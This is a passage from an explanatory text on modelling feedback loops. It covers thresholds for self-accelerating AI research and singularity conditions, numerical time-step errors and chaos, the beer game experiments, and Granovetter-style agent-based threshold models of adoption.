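In an invented AI laboratory, a 1 percent gain in software efficiency directly raises the yearly improvement in efficiency by 0.3 percent, because earlier ideas help a little with later ones. The same gain also raises the capability of the laboratory's AI by 2 percent, and each 1 percent gain in capability raises the yearly improvement by 0.3 percent. The total effect is 0.3 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.9 percent. The laboratory then lets its AI run experiments without human approval of each one, and the effect of each 1 percent gain in capability rises from 0.3 to 0.4 percent. The total effect is now 0.3 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.1 percent.

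With k at 0.5, efficiency after two years is 2.6 times its starting level at a loop strength of 0.9 and 2.9 times at 1.1, a difference few laboratories could measure. After ten years, it is 58 times its starting level at 0.9 and 1,024 times at 1.1. By year 20, it reaches 1,024 times its starting level at 0.9 and becomes infinite at 1.1.

Burtsev writes the threshold as a ratio he calls a reproduction number, which works like the number of people each infected person infects. He divides the gain in research productivity that AI feeds back into its own development by the rate at which research gets harder. In the invented laboratory, this ratio is 0.6/(1 − 0.3) = 0.86 before the change and 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 after it, so it crosses 1 exactly when the sum does. He counts only the gain that remains after the whole development process. If AI proposes ten times as many experiments but the laboratory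 has staff and machines to check only twice as many, most of the gain is lost. He also finds that just above the threshold, amplification begins so slowly that it may look like ordinary acceleration.

### A first attempt to measure the loop

Cunningham and colleagues also try to estimate how strong the loop is now. They use the ratio form and split it into three factors: the return to research (λ/β in Jones's notation), the effect of AI capability on research effort, and the effect of software efficiency on capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

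They set the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the research effort behind them both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They set the effect of efficiency on capability at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The loop then reaches the threshold if each additional point raises research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

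They compare this with a rough estimate of the productivity gain per point so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any productivity gain from AI. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is 9 percent per point, so the loop has about 60 percent of the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not currently sustaining its own acceleration, although the loop seems to be getting stronger.

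Some of the weaknesses in this estimate make 9 percent look too high. The fourfold figure comes from a survey in which engineers judged their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. It also covers only the engineers' work, but research depends on computing power and data too.

However, the 9 percent is an average over a period in which the effect was probably rising. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, each of those points added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. The calculation also combines two different models, since the engineers were describing Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8.

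The threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency that include 2.5-fold for the first stage of training at the largest scale and tenfold for the whole process. If research effort still tripled each year, the lower figure would put the threshold at 18 percent and the higher one at 7 percent. With a threshold of 7 percent, their own estimate of 9 percent would mean that self-sustaining acceleration had already begun.

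Research effort may have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham's team found almost no data on what laboratories spend on this, so their comparison of 15 with 9 is more useful for showing what to measure than for drawing a conclusion.

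### Several sectors, and output that pays for research

Adding up the paths works only if a single stock accumulates. Suppose computing power is a second stock, which grows when better software earns money that buys more chips. Suppose also that each stock's growth has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to its own level and 0.6 with respect to the other's. On its own, each stock would grow ever more slowly in percentage terms. But if both start at 1 with k = 0.5, they stay equal, and each grows by 0.5·A^0.5·A^0.6 = 0.5·A^1.1, so both reach a singularity in year 20.

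In less symmetrical cases, a modeller puts the elasticities into a matrix, with a row for each flow and a column for each stock, and uses its largest eigenvalue in place of r. Here that eigenvalue is 1.1. Burtsev applies the same method to laboratories that share software, hire one another's staff and read one another's papers. Together they can cross the threshold even if none would alone, so someone who measured each laboratory separately could miss the crossing.

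*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of model to a whole economy. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive; better chips, for example, help software researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

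*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues on the same model, explains that the threshold depends on labour's share of income, how fast returns to research diminish in each sector, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector. If that last share were the same in every sector, 13 percent would be enough. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times the impact of automating one in final goods production, because returns to research have diminished much more slowly in chips than elsewhere.

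In the model, long-run growth doubles when AI performs 8 percent of tasks, so most of the increase occurs near the threshold. In the one-sector equation, a loop too weak to sustain itself can still multiply growth that comes from outside, and this effect also rises steeply near the threshold. If AI does all the software research and computing power grows at a steady rate g, efficiency eventually grows at the rate g·λ/(β − λ). With β at 0.8, this equals g if λ is 0.4, 3g if λ is 0.6, and 7g if λ is 0.7.

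In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They describe this as an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calculation that ignores bottlenecks. They also say that if the loops are only slightly above the threshold, output may take many decades to reach the singularity.

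The formula t* = 1/(k(r − 1)) shows how both statements can be true. If r is 1.1, a quantity that initially grows 3 percent a year takes 333 years to reach its singularity, while one that initially triples every year takes nine. The six-year result is probably due as much to how fast AI software and computing power already grow as to the strength of the loops.

*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, an earlier piece from Davidson's research organisation, Forethought, gives rough odds that each of three loops could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These odds are judgements rather than measurements, but Trammell and Korinek reach a compatible conclusion in their review of the economics of advanced AI. They find that fully automating production, so that machines can build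 more machines, would by itself raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research might not. The loops that run through the wider economy may well be stronger, but Cunningham and colleagues expect them to be slower.

### Loops that weaken as they run

The 13 percent threshold depends on a Cobb-Douglas production function, which multiplies together the outputs of all tasks, each raised to a fixed power. A 1 percent increase in the work that AI does therefore always raises output by the same percentage, no matter how plentiful that work is relative to human work.

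Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti objected in a 2026 working paper that such effects do not stay constant. If some tasks still need people, a growing supply of AI workers lowers the elasticity of output with respect to those workers, and growth gradually slows. The loop may begin above the threshold and fall below it as the number of AI workers increases.

An example from Cunningham and colleagues shows how quickly a loop can weaken. Suppose training an AI model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. At first, making that process 1 percent more efficient makes training as a whole 0.5 percent more efficient. Once the process is ten times as efficient, it uses only an eleventh of the computing power training still needs, and another 1 percent improvement adds just 0.09 percent. The strength of a loop through this process would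 then have fallen from 0.8 to 0.15. Training as a whole can never become more than twice as efficient, however much AI improves that process.

Davidson and colleagues accept that these bottlenecks are important, but argue that AI will also take over new tasks, and that explosive growth remains possible if it does so fast enough. In the training example, AI would have to start improving the second process before progress on the first stopped mattering. This reply is sound, but it makes the argument from the 13 percent figure much weaker. If bottlenecks matter, the outcome depends on how fast the number of tasks AI can perform rises, not just on how many it can perform today.

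A loop can also weaken because good ideas run out, even if AI performs every task. In Burtsev's model, capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current approach to AI, and at a capability of x the difficulty of research increases at a rate of 2/(1 − x). Suppose the gain that AI feeds back into research stays at 3, a number invented for this example. The reproduction number starts at 1.5, then falls to 1 when capability is a third of the way to the limit and to 0.3 at four-fifths. Capability keeps rising, but after the first third, small gains no longer lead to larger ones. A new approach to AI could raise the limit and start another period of amplification.

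In other cases the loop stays strong but its effects do not reach the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may rapidly get better at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as optimising algorithms, without getting better at most other work. Software efficiency would then accelerate but economic output would not. A model with one variable for all AI capability could not represent this difference.

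### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

In the equation dA/dt = k·A^r, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this is a property of the power law rather than of feedback in general. His counterexample is

dA/dt = A·log A

The growth rate here is log A, which rises without limit as A rises, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. To solve the equation, let B = log A. Then dB/dt = B, so B grows exponentially and A = A₀^(eᵗ), where A₀ is the starting value. Starting from 10, A is about 520 after one unit of time, 25 million after two, and 10²⁰ after three, but it is still finite at every date.

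The difference lies in how quickly the doubling time shrinks. With the power law and r = 1.1, each doubling takes 93 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take a finite time. In Ord's equation, the time for the nth doubling shrinks roughly like 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. For any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A) with f always positive, the time to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting value to infinity. There is a singularity only if this integral is finite.

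This matters to anyone trying to detect an explosion by measuring elasticities. In Ord's equation, the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A is 1 + 1/log A. It is always above 1, so the equation meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration at every level of A without producing a singularity. The elasticity is 1.43 when A is 10 and 1.07 when A is a million. A laboratory that measured 1.07 could not tell whether the elasticity would stay there, leading to a singularity, or keep falling towards 1. Ord concludes that such measurements are evidence for or against an explosion but cannot settle the question, because a singularity depends on how f behaves at every level of A, including levels that nobody has reached.

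He suggests that A·log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the others share their results, so that each researcher's contribution is proportional to log A. He concedes that this is a narrow case, since even a modest increase in the difficulty of research would upset it. He thinks growth of this kind becomes far more likely once a model includes the generation time, which is the time one cycle of the loop takes, because a loop with a minimum cycle time cannot complete infinitely many cycles before a fixed date.

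### Where the formulas run out

A threshold that is obvious in a formula can be easy to miss in a simulation. Suppose a modeller runs the power law for 50 years with k = 0.5 and r = 1.01. At the end, A is 43 times as large as it would have been with r = 1, which looks like somewhat faster exponential growth. Nothing in the output indicates the singularity in year 200. If the modeller ran the simulation thousands of times with different values of λ and β, the results would span many orders of magnitude, but the modeller would need some luck to notice that the boundary between the two kinds of growth is exactly λ = β.

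The formulas stop working when the elasticities change during the run. Suppose that in the case with r = 1.1, which would otherwise reach its singularity in year 20, a bottleneck lowers the exponent to 0.9 without a jump in the growth rate. The value of A in year 20 then depends on when the bottleneck occurs. It is about 1 million if the exponent changes in year 10 and about 1 billion if it changes in year 15.

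That calculation needs only two formulas, one for each period, because the exponent changes only once, on a known date. In a more realistic model, the exponent falls as human tasks become bottlenecks and rises as AI takes over some of those tasks. How soon AI takes them over depends on its capability and on how much computing power its owners can afford, both of which depend on how fast A has been growing. The modeller therefore has to calculate the path one step at a time to find out whether the loop stays above the threshold long enough to matter.

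## Time steps and delays: numerical and laboratory experiments

A modeller who calculates a path step by step has to choose how long each step should be. Steps that are too long can produce swings, impossible values and even chaos that the equations rule out. But some real processes also move in steps, and shortening the step would make a model of such a process worse.

### Euler's method

The simplest way to step through continuous equations bears the name of the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler. The computer works out how fast each stock is changing now, assumes that it will go on changing at that speed for the whole time step, h, and updates the stock:

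next value = current value + h × current rate of change

Euler's method is inaccurate here because it assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step. If the savings account pays its 5 percent continuously, the 1,000 euros grow to 2,718 euros in twenty years. Euler's method gives 2,653 euros with yearly steps, 2,685 with half-yearly steps and 2,713 with monthly steps, so the errors are about 65, 33 and 6 euros. Halving the step roughly halves the error, because each shorter step is about a quarter as wrong and there are twice as many of them. Most modelling software also offers methods that calculate the rate of change several times within each step, and their errors shrink much faster as the step gets shorter.

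In the example of capability, adoption and friction, the yearly step matters far more. If firms adopt the tool all year round, and the equations describe that continuous process, adoption in year 6 is 98 percent rather than 85. This 13-point difference is nearly as large as the 15-point fall in adoption when we removed the friction loop from the yearly model.

### The worked example after year 6

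If we let the yearly run continue past year 6, the results soon make no sense:

| Year | Capability, yearly steps | Adoption, yearly steps | Adoption, half-yearly steps | Adoption, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.93 | 55.1% | 68.3% | 83.0% |
| 6 | 3.84 | 85.1% | 97.3% | 98.5% |
| 7 | 5.26 | 110.5% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| 8 | 7.48 | 69.5% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| 9 | 10.01 | 142.4% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
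| 10 | 14.86 | −486.3% | 69.1% | 100.0% |

None of this can happen in the continuous equations, because the factor 1 − a slows the rise to zero as adoption approaches 100 percent. With a yearly step, however, the computer applies the speed at the start of the year to all twelve months, including those after the last firm has adopted.

We can work out when this will happen. Near full adoption, friction is close to 0.5, so adoption rises at about 0.3·C·(1 − a)/0.5 = 0.6·C·(1 − a) a year. A step of length h therefore multiplies the remaining gap, 1 − a, by about

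1 − 0.6·C·h

If this factor is between 0 and 1, the gap shrinks smoothly. If it is between −1 and 0, adoption overshoots and comes back, with each overshoot smaller than the last. If it is below −1, each overshoot is larger than the last. With yearly steps, the factor passes −1 when capability reaches 3.33, during year 5.

With half-yearly steps the limit is a capability of 6.67, which the model reaches just after year 7. The half-yearly run still looks healthy in year 8, because the gap is by then a fraction of a percent and needs several steps to grow. Monthly steps move the limit to a capability of 40, which arrives at about year 11. Since capability never stops growing in this model, it eventually defeats any fixed step. (With very short steps the gap may have rounded to exactly zero by then, in which case the run stays at 100 percent by luck.)

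Many programs therefore adjust the step as they go. One common method takes a full step, repeats it as two half steps, and shortens the step if the two results differ by more than a set tolerance. In our example the steps would get shorter as capability rose.

Another remedy is an update that respects the limit. If we hold capability and friction constant during a step, adoption follows a logistic curve, and its formula gives the value at the end of the step:

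next a = a·eᵐ/(1 − a + a·eᵐ), with m = 0.3·C·h/F

This update can never push adoption above 100 percent. Starting from the yearly run's values in year 6, it gives 97.7 percent in year 7 instead of 110.5 percent. But if we use it with yearly steps from the start, adoption in year 6 is 86 percent, still 12 points too low, because each step uses the capability from a year earlier. Capping adoption at 100 percent is worse because it removes the only visible sign that the step is too long.

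### Logistic growth and chaos

The messaging service has only one stock, so it shows more clearly what a long step can do. If people join continuously, the share of the town that uses the service, s, follows ds/dt = 0.5·s·(1 − s), with time in months, and rises smoothly to 100 percent. Euler's method turns this into

next s = s + 0.5·h·s·(1 − s)

If we write r for 1 + 0.5·h and measure the share in different units, with x = s·(r − 1)/r, the rule becomes

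next x = r·x·(1 − x)

Mathematicians call this the logistic map. (Its r has nothing to do with the exponent in the equation for AI growth.) The ecologist Robert May made it famous in 1976 by showing how complicated the results of such a simple rule can be. A longer step means a larger r:

| Step | r | What the simulated service does |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 2.8 | Overshoots, then settles at 100 percent of the town |
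| 4.4 months | 3.2 | Ends up alternating between 75 and 116 percent |
| 5.8 months | 3.9 | Wanders between 13 and 131 percent without ever repeating |

The last case is chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting value grow until the paths are far apart. Two runs that start at x = 0.1 and x = 0.1001, a difference of about one user in the town of 10,000, stay close for ten steps. After 16 steps, users make up 110 percent of the town in one run and 22 percent in the other.

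The chaos comes entirely from the time step, because the model keeps adding users for almost six months without updating the number of non-users. We therefore can't learn anything about messaging services from these results. May was instead considering populations such as insects that breed once a year and die before their young hatch, so next year's number depends on this year's in a single jump. In a model of such insects, r describes how fast they breed, the yearly step is part of the biology, and any chaos is a property of the modelled population. Shortening the step would remove the chaos and make the model wrong.

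To tell the two cases apart, a modeller can halve the step and run the model again. If the swings shrink or disappear, the step was causing them, and the modeller has to ask whether anything real happens at that interval. The number of stocks is another clue. Morecroft recounts that Mass and Senge, after their argument about the rabbits, gave a proof in words that a continuous system needs at least two stocks to oscillate. So when a one-stock model of a continuous process oscillates, the modeller should suspect the step. Chaos needs at least three stocks, if the system has no delays and no outside rhythm.

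### Generation time

AI research may be more like the insects than the messaging service. A new model must be trained and tested before it can help build the next one, so the benefits of an improvement arrive after a delay. If so, a modeller's choice of time step may also be a claim about how often progress can compound.

The solution of the equation dA/dt = 0.5·A^1.1 becomes infinite in year 20. In a simulation with yearly steps, A reaches 120 in year 10 instead of 1,024. It reaches about 206,000 in year 20, and the simulation continues into year 21. If research compounds continuously, these differences are very large Euler errors. But if a laboratory can use its improvements only once a year, the yearly figures are right, and the infinity arises only because the equation treats growth as continuous.

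Ord builds a general argument on this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If the generation time is constant, the loop completes only finitely many rounds before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A must be finite on that date, even if the gains per round are larger. For example, if A rose by A² each year rather than by 0.5·A^1.1, it would grow much faster but would still be finite every year.

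A singularity therefore requires rounds to shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take two years. If the second takes half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, they don't shorten fast enough. Ord proves that the only other condition needed is that A grows without bound. Adding 1 to A in every round is enough. He illustrates this with a toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI takes over making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, and the AI then works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

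People watching for an explosion often track the doubling time of AI capabilities, but it can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays at, say, six months, if every round brings a larger gain than the last. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops are slow, such as designing the successor to today's chip-making machines, which may take decades. An AI agent can improve the software around it in seconds, but he expects these quick gains to run out unless the model improves too. If generation time reaches a floor and each round multiplies A by the same factor, growth speeds up for a while and then settles into a fast exponential until it meets some other limit.

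Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a similar result with a delay instead of rounds. In their model the research workforce depends on the AI of some months ago, because deployment takes time. They prove that any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity, but growth is still fast. With a delay of three months and their illustrative parameters, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A system that had already improved tenfold would be a hundred times better than at the start after one doubling, and ten thousand times better after two. The proof applies only if every improvement passes through the delay, so it does not cover a laboratory where some improvements feed back at once.

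People who use continuous equations have a good reply, part of which Ord grants. A model of AI progress only has to fit a finite range, and within that range short rounds look continuous. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the sound also builds up in discrete rounds, but Ord notes that they are often too brief to hear. Laboratories also don't have to release their improvements all at once. They can start using better prompts and cheaper ways of running a model during the next training run.

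Another result from Li and colleagues supports this reply. In their model, improvements arrive one at a time at random, and each multiplies A by a fixed factor. The waits tend to get shorter as A rises. As the improvements get smaller, the date of the singularity approaches the date in the continuous equation, which is 16.7 months with their illustrative parameters. If each improvement raises A by 10 percent, the average date is 17.0 months. If each multiplies A by ten, the average is 25 months, and the middle 90 percent of dates run from 7 to 57 months. So discrete progress does not by itself prevent a singularity. But the model allows the wait between improvements to shrink without limit, which Ord doubts.

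Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note published before Ord's paper, examines the slowest step. Training a leading model took about three months at the time, but a laboratory that makes its training method twice as efficient can train an equally good model in half the time. On the note's central estimate, software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which the laboratory uses to shorten its training runs. Progress still accelerates, but about 20 percent more slowly.

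Retraining slows progress more if AI takes over research suddenly, before training runs have become shorter. In the note's spreadsheet model, which starts from a 100-day training run, software becomes infinite after about 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. With a 30-day run, retraining roughly doubles the time instead of tripling it.

This is a strong answer to the claim that today's training times will stop acceleration. It is much weaker against the claim that training time has a minimum, because it assumes that laboratories can keep splitting training among more chips working in parallel. The note warns that retraining could slow progress much more if they can't. Over a few years, the choice between continuous and stepwise equations probably matters less than how much growth happens in one generation. A three-month training cycle makes little difference if capability doubles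 once a year. But if capability doubles every month, the continuous equation assumes that each new system helps with research long before anyone could have trained it.

### Delays in balancing loops

A delay mainly slows growth in a reinforcing loop, but in a balancing loop it can turn a smooth correction into a cycle. Suppose a shop sells 100 bottles a week, and its manager wants to keep 200 in stock but has only 180. Every week the manager orders 100 bottles plus half the shortfall.

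| Week | Delivery after one week | Delivery after four weeks, goods on order ignored | Delivery after four weeks, goods on order counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 4 | 199 | 190 | 190 |
| 8 | 200 | 225 | 199 |
| 15 | 200 | 170 | 200 |
| 22 | 200 | 236 | 200 |

If deliveries take one week, the shortage halves every week. If they take four weeks, the manager sees the same 20 bottles missing for four weeks in a row and orders ten extra each time. When the first ten arrive, thirty more are on their way, although only ten are still missing. The stock overshoots and the manager cuts orders, but the cut also takes four weeks to affect deliveries. Each swing is larger than the last, even though customers buy exactly 100 bottles a week throughout. The swings would die out if the manager corrected less than about 45 percent of the shortage each week.

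A manager who counts the goods on order can still order 50 percent of the shortfall each week. After ordering ten extra bottles, this manager treats only ten as still missing, orders five more the next week, and never overshoots. The delivery time is the same in both cases, so the cycle requires both a delay and a decision rule that ignores it.

### The beer game

Experiments can test whether real people ignore goods on order, and the best-known one uses the beer distribution game. MIT Technology Review's *The Beer Game* (2013) describes it as a table game from the late 1950s and reports that roughly 400 new students at MIT's management school played it that August. The players form a supply chain of factory, distributor, wholesaler and retailer. Each receives orders from the next player down the chain and decides how much to order from the next one up. Orders and shipments take time to arrive,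 and the aim is to keep total costs low.

Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, used the game as a controlled experiment, and Sterman (1989) is the journal version. He compared the players' orders with the best possible ones and found that they diverged significantly and systematically. Stocks and orders went through large swings, with a regular pattern in their size and timing along the chain. To explain the orders, he proposed a rule with three parts:

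order = expected sales + α·(target stock − stock) + β·(target amount on order − amount on order)

α is the fraction of a shortage in stock that the player tries to make up in each period, and β is the corresponding fraction for goods on order. In the example of the shop, α is 0.5, and β is 0 for the manager who ignores goods on order and 0.5 for the one who counts them. Sterman estimated such parameters from the players' decisions, and the rule explained their behaviour well. The players failed to allow for what they had ordered but not yet received. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives.

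Most players also blamed outside events for the swings, although their own orders had caused the swings. Sterman suggests that this stops people from learning, because a manager who blames the customers will try to forecast demand better instead of changing the ordering rule.

Not knowing what customers would do gave the players good reason to order cautiously, but it can't fully explain the swings in orders. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, Croson and Donohue (2006) report two experiments in which they told all players the probability distribution of customer demand and removed the usual commercial reasons for uneven orders. The swings persisted. *Experimental Economics and Supply-Chain Management*, a survey of experiments with the game, also finds that players give too little weight to goods on order. It suggests sharing data on stocks and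 sales along the chain and shortening the delays.

The cycles might still arise because no player in the chain can be sure that the others will order sensibly. Sterman (1989), in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, used a task with only one player, who orders equipment for the whole capital-producing sector of a simulated economy in two-year periods. The score is the average gap between desired production and capacity. Participants produced large cycles although nothing outside their control was oscillating. The same kind of ordering rule explained, on average, 85 percent of the variance in their decisions.

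People make mistakes even when there is no delay and nothing to control. In a series of experiments published in 2009, Matthew Cronin, Cleotilde Gonzalez and Sterman showed well-educated adults a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute, and asked when the most people were inside. The answer is the moment when the two lines cross and more people start to leave than enter. Many participants instead judged the stock, the number of people inside, by the shape of a flow, and chose the moment when the most people were entering or when the gap between the lines was widest.

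These experiments are good evidence against trusting intuition about feedback, including an expert's intuition about what a model will do, but much weaker evidence that simulations of real economies are right. In the beer game the experimenter wrote the rules, so a simulation that follows them describes the system correctly. The modeller of a real market has to find out the rules, and may leave out the goods on order just as the players did. The experiments are more directly useful for writing a model's equations. They suggest that a model of stock-keeping or investment should include people who partly ignore what they have already ordered, and they give the modeller a way to measure how much they ignore.

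## Simulating individual people and firms

The model of the trade association represents adoption as a single share of firms, so it treats every firm without the tool as equally likely to adopt it next. In reality, some firms buy any new tool, while others wait until most of their competitors have it. An agent-based model, which follows each firm separately, can include these differences, and the total adoption it predicts can be very different from a prediction based on the average firm.

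### From one share to a hundred firms

Suppose the association has 100 members and wants to know how many will eventually use the tool. The modeller begins by listing the agents and how they differ. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each agent one number, a threshold. His main example was a crowd deciding whether to riot, but he also had strikes, voting and the spread of innovations in mind. A firm's threshold is the number of other firms that must already use the tool before the benefits of adopting begin to exceed the costs for that firm, and it adopts too. A firm with a threshold of 0 adopts even if no other firm has.

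The modeller then decides what each agent knows and how it uses that knowledge. In the simplest version, every firm knows exactly how many others use the tool, adopts it once that number reaches the firm's threshold, and never gives it up. In a more realistic version, firms might know only last year's number.

The modeler must next decide who influences whom. Granovetter first let everyone respond to everyone else equally, then gave friends twice the weight of strangers. Suppose a firm will adopt a tool once half of 100 firms have done so, and 48 have. If it counts every firm equally, it waits. But if it works closely with 20 of the firms, 15 of which have the tool, and counts those 20 twice, it sees 63 users out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and adopts. *Granovetter's threshold model of collective behaviour*, a downloadable program by Bravo, runs the model on several kinds of network.

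The order in which agents act also affects how fast adoption spreads. Suppose the thresholds run from 0 to 99. If all firms decide at once, each responds to the number of users at the end of the previous step, so one firm adopts per step and full adoption takes 100 steps. If they decide one after another, starting with the lowest threshold, all 100 adopt in the first round. In the reverse order, they need 100 rounds. The final number of users is the same each time because no firm gives the tool up, but a modeller who wants to predict when firms will adopt has to know which order is realistic.

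Most agent-based models also include chance, for instance in who meets whom. A computer calculates its random numbers from a starting number called the seed, so the same seed reproduces the same run exactly. This helps other people check the work, but one run shows only one possible outcome, so modellers repeat the simulation with many seeds and report how much the results vary. If something happens in 37 of 100 runs, the estimated probability of 37 percent is typically off by about 5 percentage points.

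### One threshold out of a hundred

In Granovetter's best-known example, one person has a threshold of 0, one has 1, one has 2, and so on up to 99. Translated to firms, the first firm adopts, which brings in the firm with a threshold of 1. These two bring in the firm with a threshold of 2, and the chain continues until all 100 use the tool. Now raise the second firm's threshold from 1 to 2. The first firm still adopts, but no other firm is content with a single example, so adoption stops there. Changing a different firm's threshold by 1 stops the chain at a different point:

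| Thresholds | Average threshold | Firms that adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, … 99 | 49.50 | 100 |
| The same, but 1 becomes 2 | 49.51 | 1 |
| The same, but 50 becomes 51 | 49.51 | 50 |
| The same, but 0 becomes 1 | 49.51 | 0 |

The average threshold barely moves because every firm has equal weight and only one of the 100 has changed, by one point. But in the chain, each firm's adoption depends on all the firms before it. Raising the one threshold from 1 to 2 removes the only firm that would have followed the first, so the other 98 don't adopt either. A model built on one average firm, with a threshold of about 50, would predict no adoption in any of the four cases.

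An industry analyst would probably call the first group of firms eager and the second conservative, although the two groups differ in only one of their 100 firms. Granovetter imagined newspapers making the same mistake about two crowds, and warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

Real thresholds are unlikely to be so evenly spaced, but Granovetter found a similar jump when they followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the final number of participants rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2. With a standard deviation of 12, about four firms would adopt, and with 13, practically all of them would, because the wider spread gives just enough firms low thresholds to keep adoption spreading.

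This calculation doesn't strictly need separate agents. If every firm watches all the others, the share of users in the next step is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where r is the share of firms using the tool and F(r) is the share of firms with a threshold of r or less. A modeller who works with totals could use this equation, provided they knew the whole distribution of thresholds. It no longer works once firms give some of the others more weight. Granovetter's group tried repeatedly to derive the general results for friendship networks, failed, and turned to simulation. With the ladder from 0 to 99, the most common result under most of the friendship patterns they tried was a single participant instead of 100.

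Random differences in group membership can have the same effect. Suppose the thresholds in a large economy are spread evenly from 0 to 99, and each trade association is a random sample of 100 firms. By Granovetter's calculation, 37 percent of such groups contain no firm with a threshold of 0, so adoption never starts. Another 14 percent contain one firm with a threshold of 0 but none with a threshold of 1, so adoption stops after the first firm. In about half of all associations, then, at most one firm adopts.

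### Agents that break their own rules

A firm in Granovetter's model with a threshold of 2 would wait forever after seeing one user. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced this strict rule with a probability of taking part in each step:

p = 1/(1 + e^(m(T − L)))

Here T is the agent's threshold, L is the percentage already taking part, and m sets how closely agents keep to their thresholds. With m at 0.2, when 1 percent are already taking part, a firm with a threshold of 2 has a 45 percent chance of adopting, while a firm with a threshold of 20 has a 2 percent chance. Agents can also drop out.

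Macy and Evtushenko found that random behaviour often made total participation easier to predict. They simulated 100 groups of 100 agents at Granovetter's critical point, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. With strict thresholds, a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the others stalled, so hardly any group was close to the average of about 25 percent. With slightly random behaviour, practically all the groups reached full participation within 25 steps, because someone eventually joined by chance wherever a gap in the thresholds would have stopped the spread.

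This makes the change from 1 to 2 less convincing as a description of real firms, since a single missing follower would rarely stop an industry for good. But randomness steadies the results only when there are many agents and enough time. In groups of ten, the results were still widely scattered after 100 steps. An industry with ten large firms may be closer to that case, and if firms reconsider a purchase once a quarter, 25 steps take more than six years. In groups with too few low thresholds to get started, randomness made the results harder to predict, because some groups took off that would have reliably failed under strict thresholds.

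### More parameters and harder calibration

The association's aggregate model had five parameters. A version with 100 separate firms has 100 thresholds and up to 9,900 links, each connecting a firm to another it watches. Nobody can measure all of these, so modellers usually assume a distribution, such as a bell curve, and estimate only its average and spread. But the result may depend on details of the distribution's shape that no survey could detect.

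Calibration also takes far more computing. Trying ten values for each of four parameters gives 10,000 combinations, and running each with 100 seeds takes a million runs. The data also usually record only totals. If one firm in a hundred uses the tool, the total doesn't show whether the other 99 are all reluctant or would adopt one after another once a second firm did. In the second case, a subsidy to one more firm could bring in the other 98. To find out which is true, the association would have to ask firms individually what they are waiting for.

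Simulating individual people and firms is worth the extra work when the answer depends on who the early users are or whom they influence. If firms respond mainly to price, a model that tracks only totals may do nearly as well with far fewer guesses.

### Eight copies of one market

We normally can't rerun history to check whether a product that succeeded would succeed again. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a market that they could run in several copies at once. Their website let a total of 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands in two successive experiments.

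In each experiment, the computer randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, who also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its market share between all pairs of worlds. For example, if a song had 1, 2 and 6 percent of the downloads in three worlds, the differences would be 1, 4 and 5 points, and its unpredictability would be their average, 3.3 points. They averaged the unpredictability of all 48 songs.

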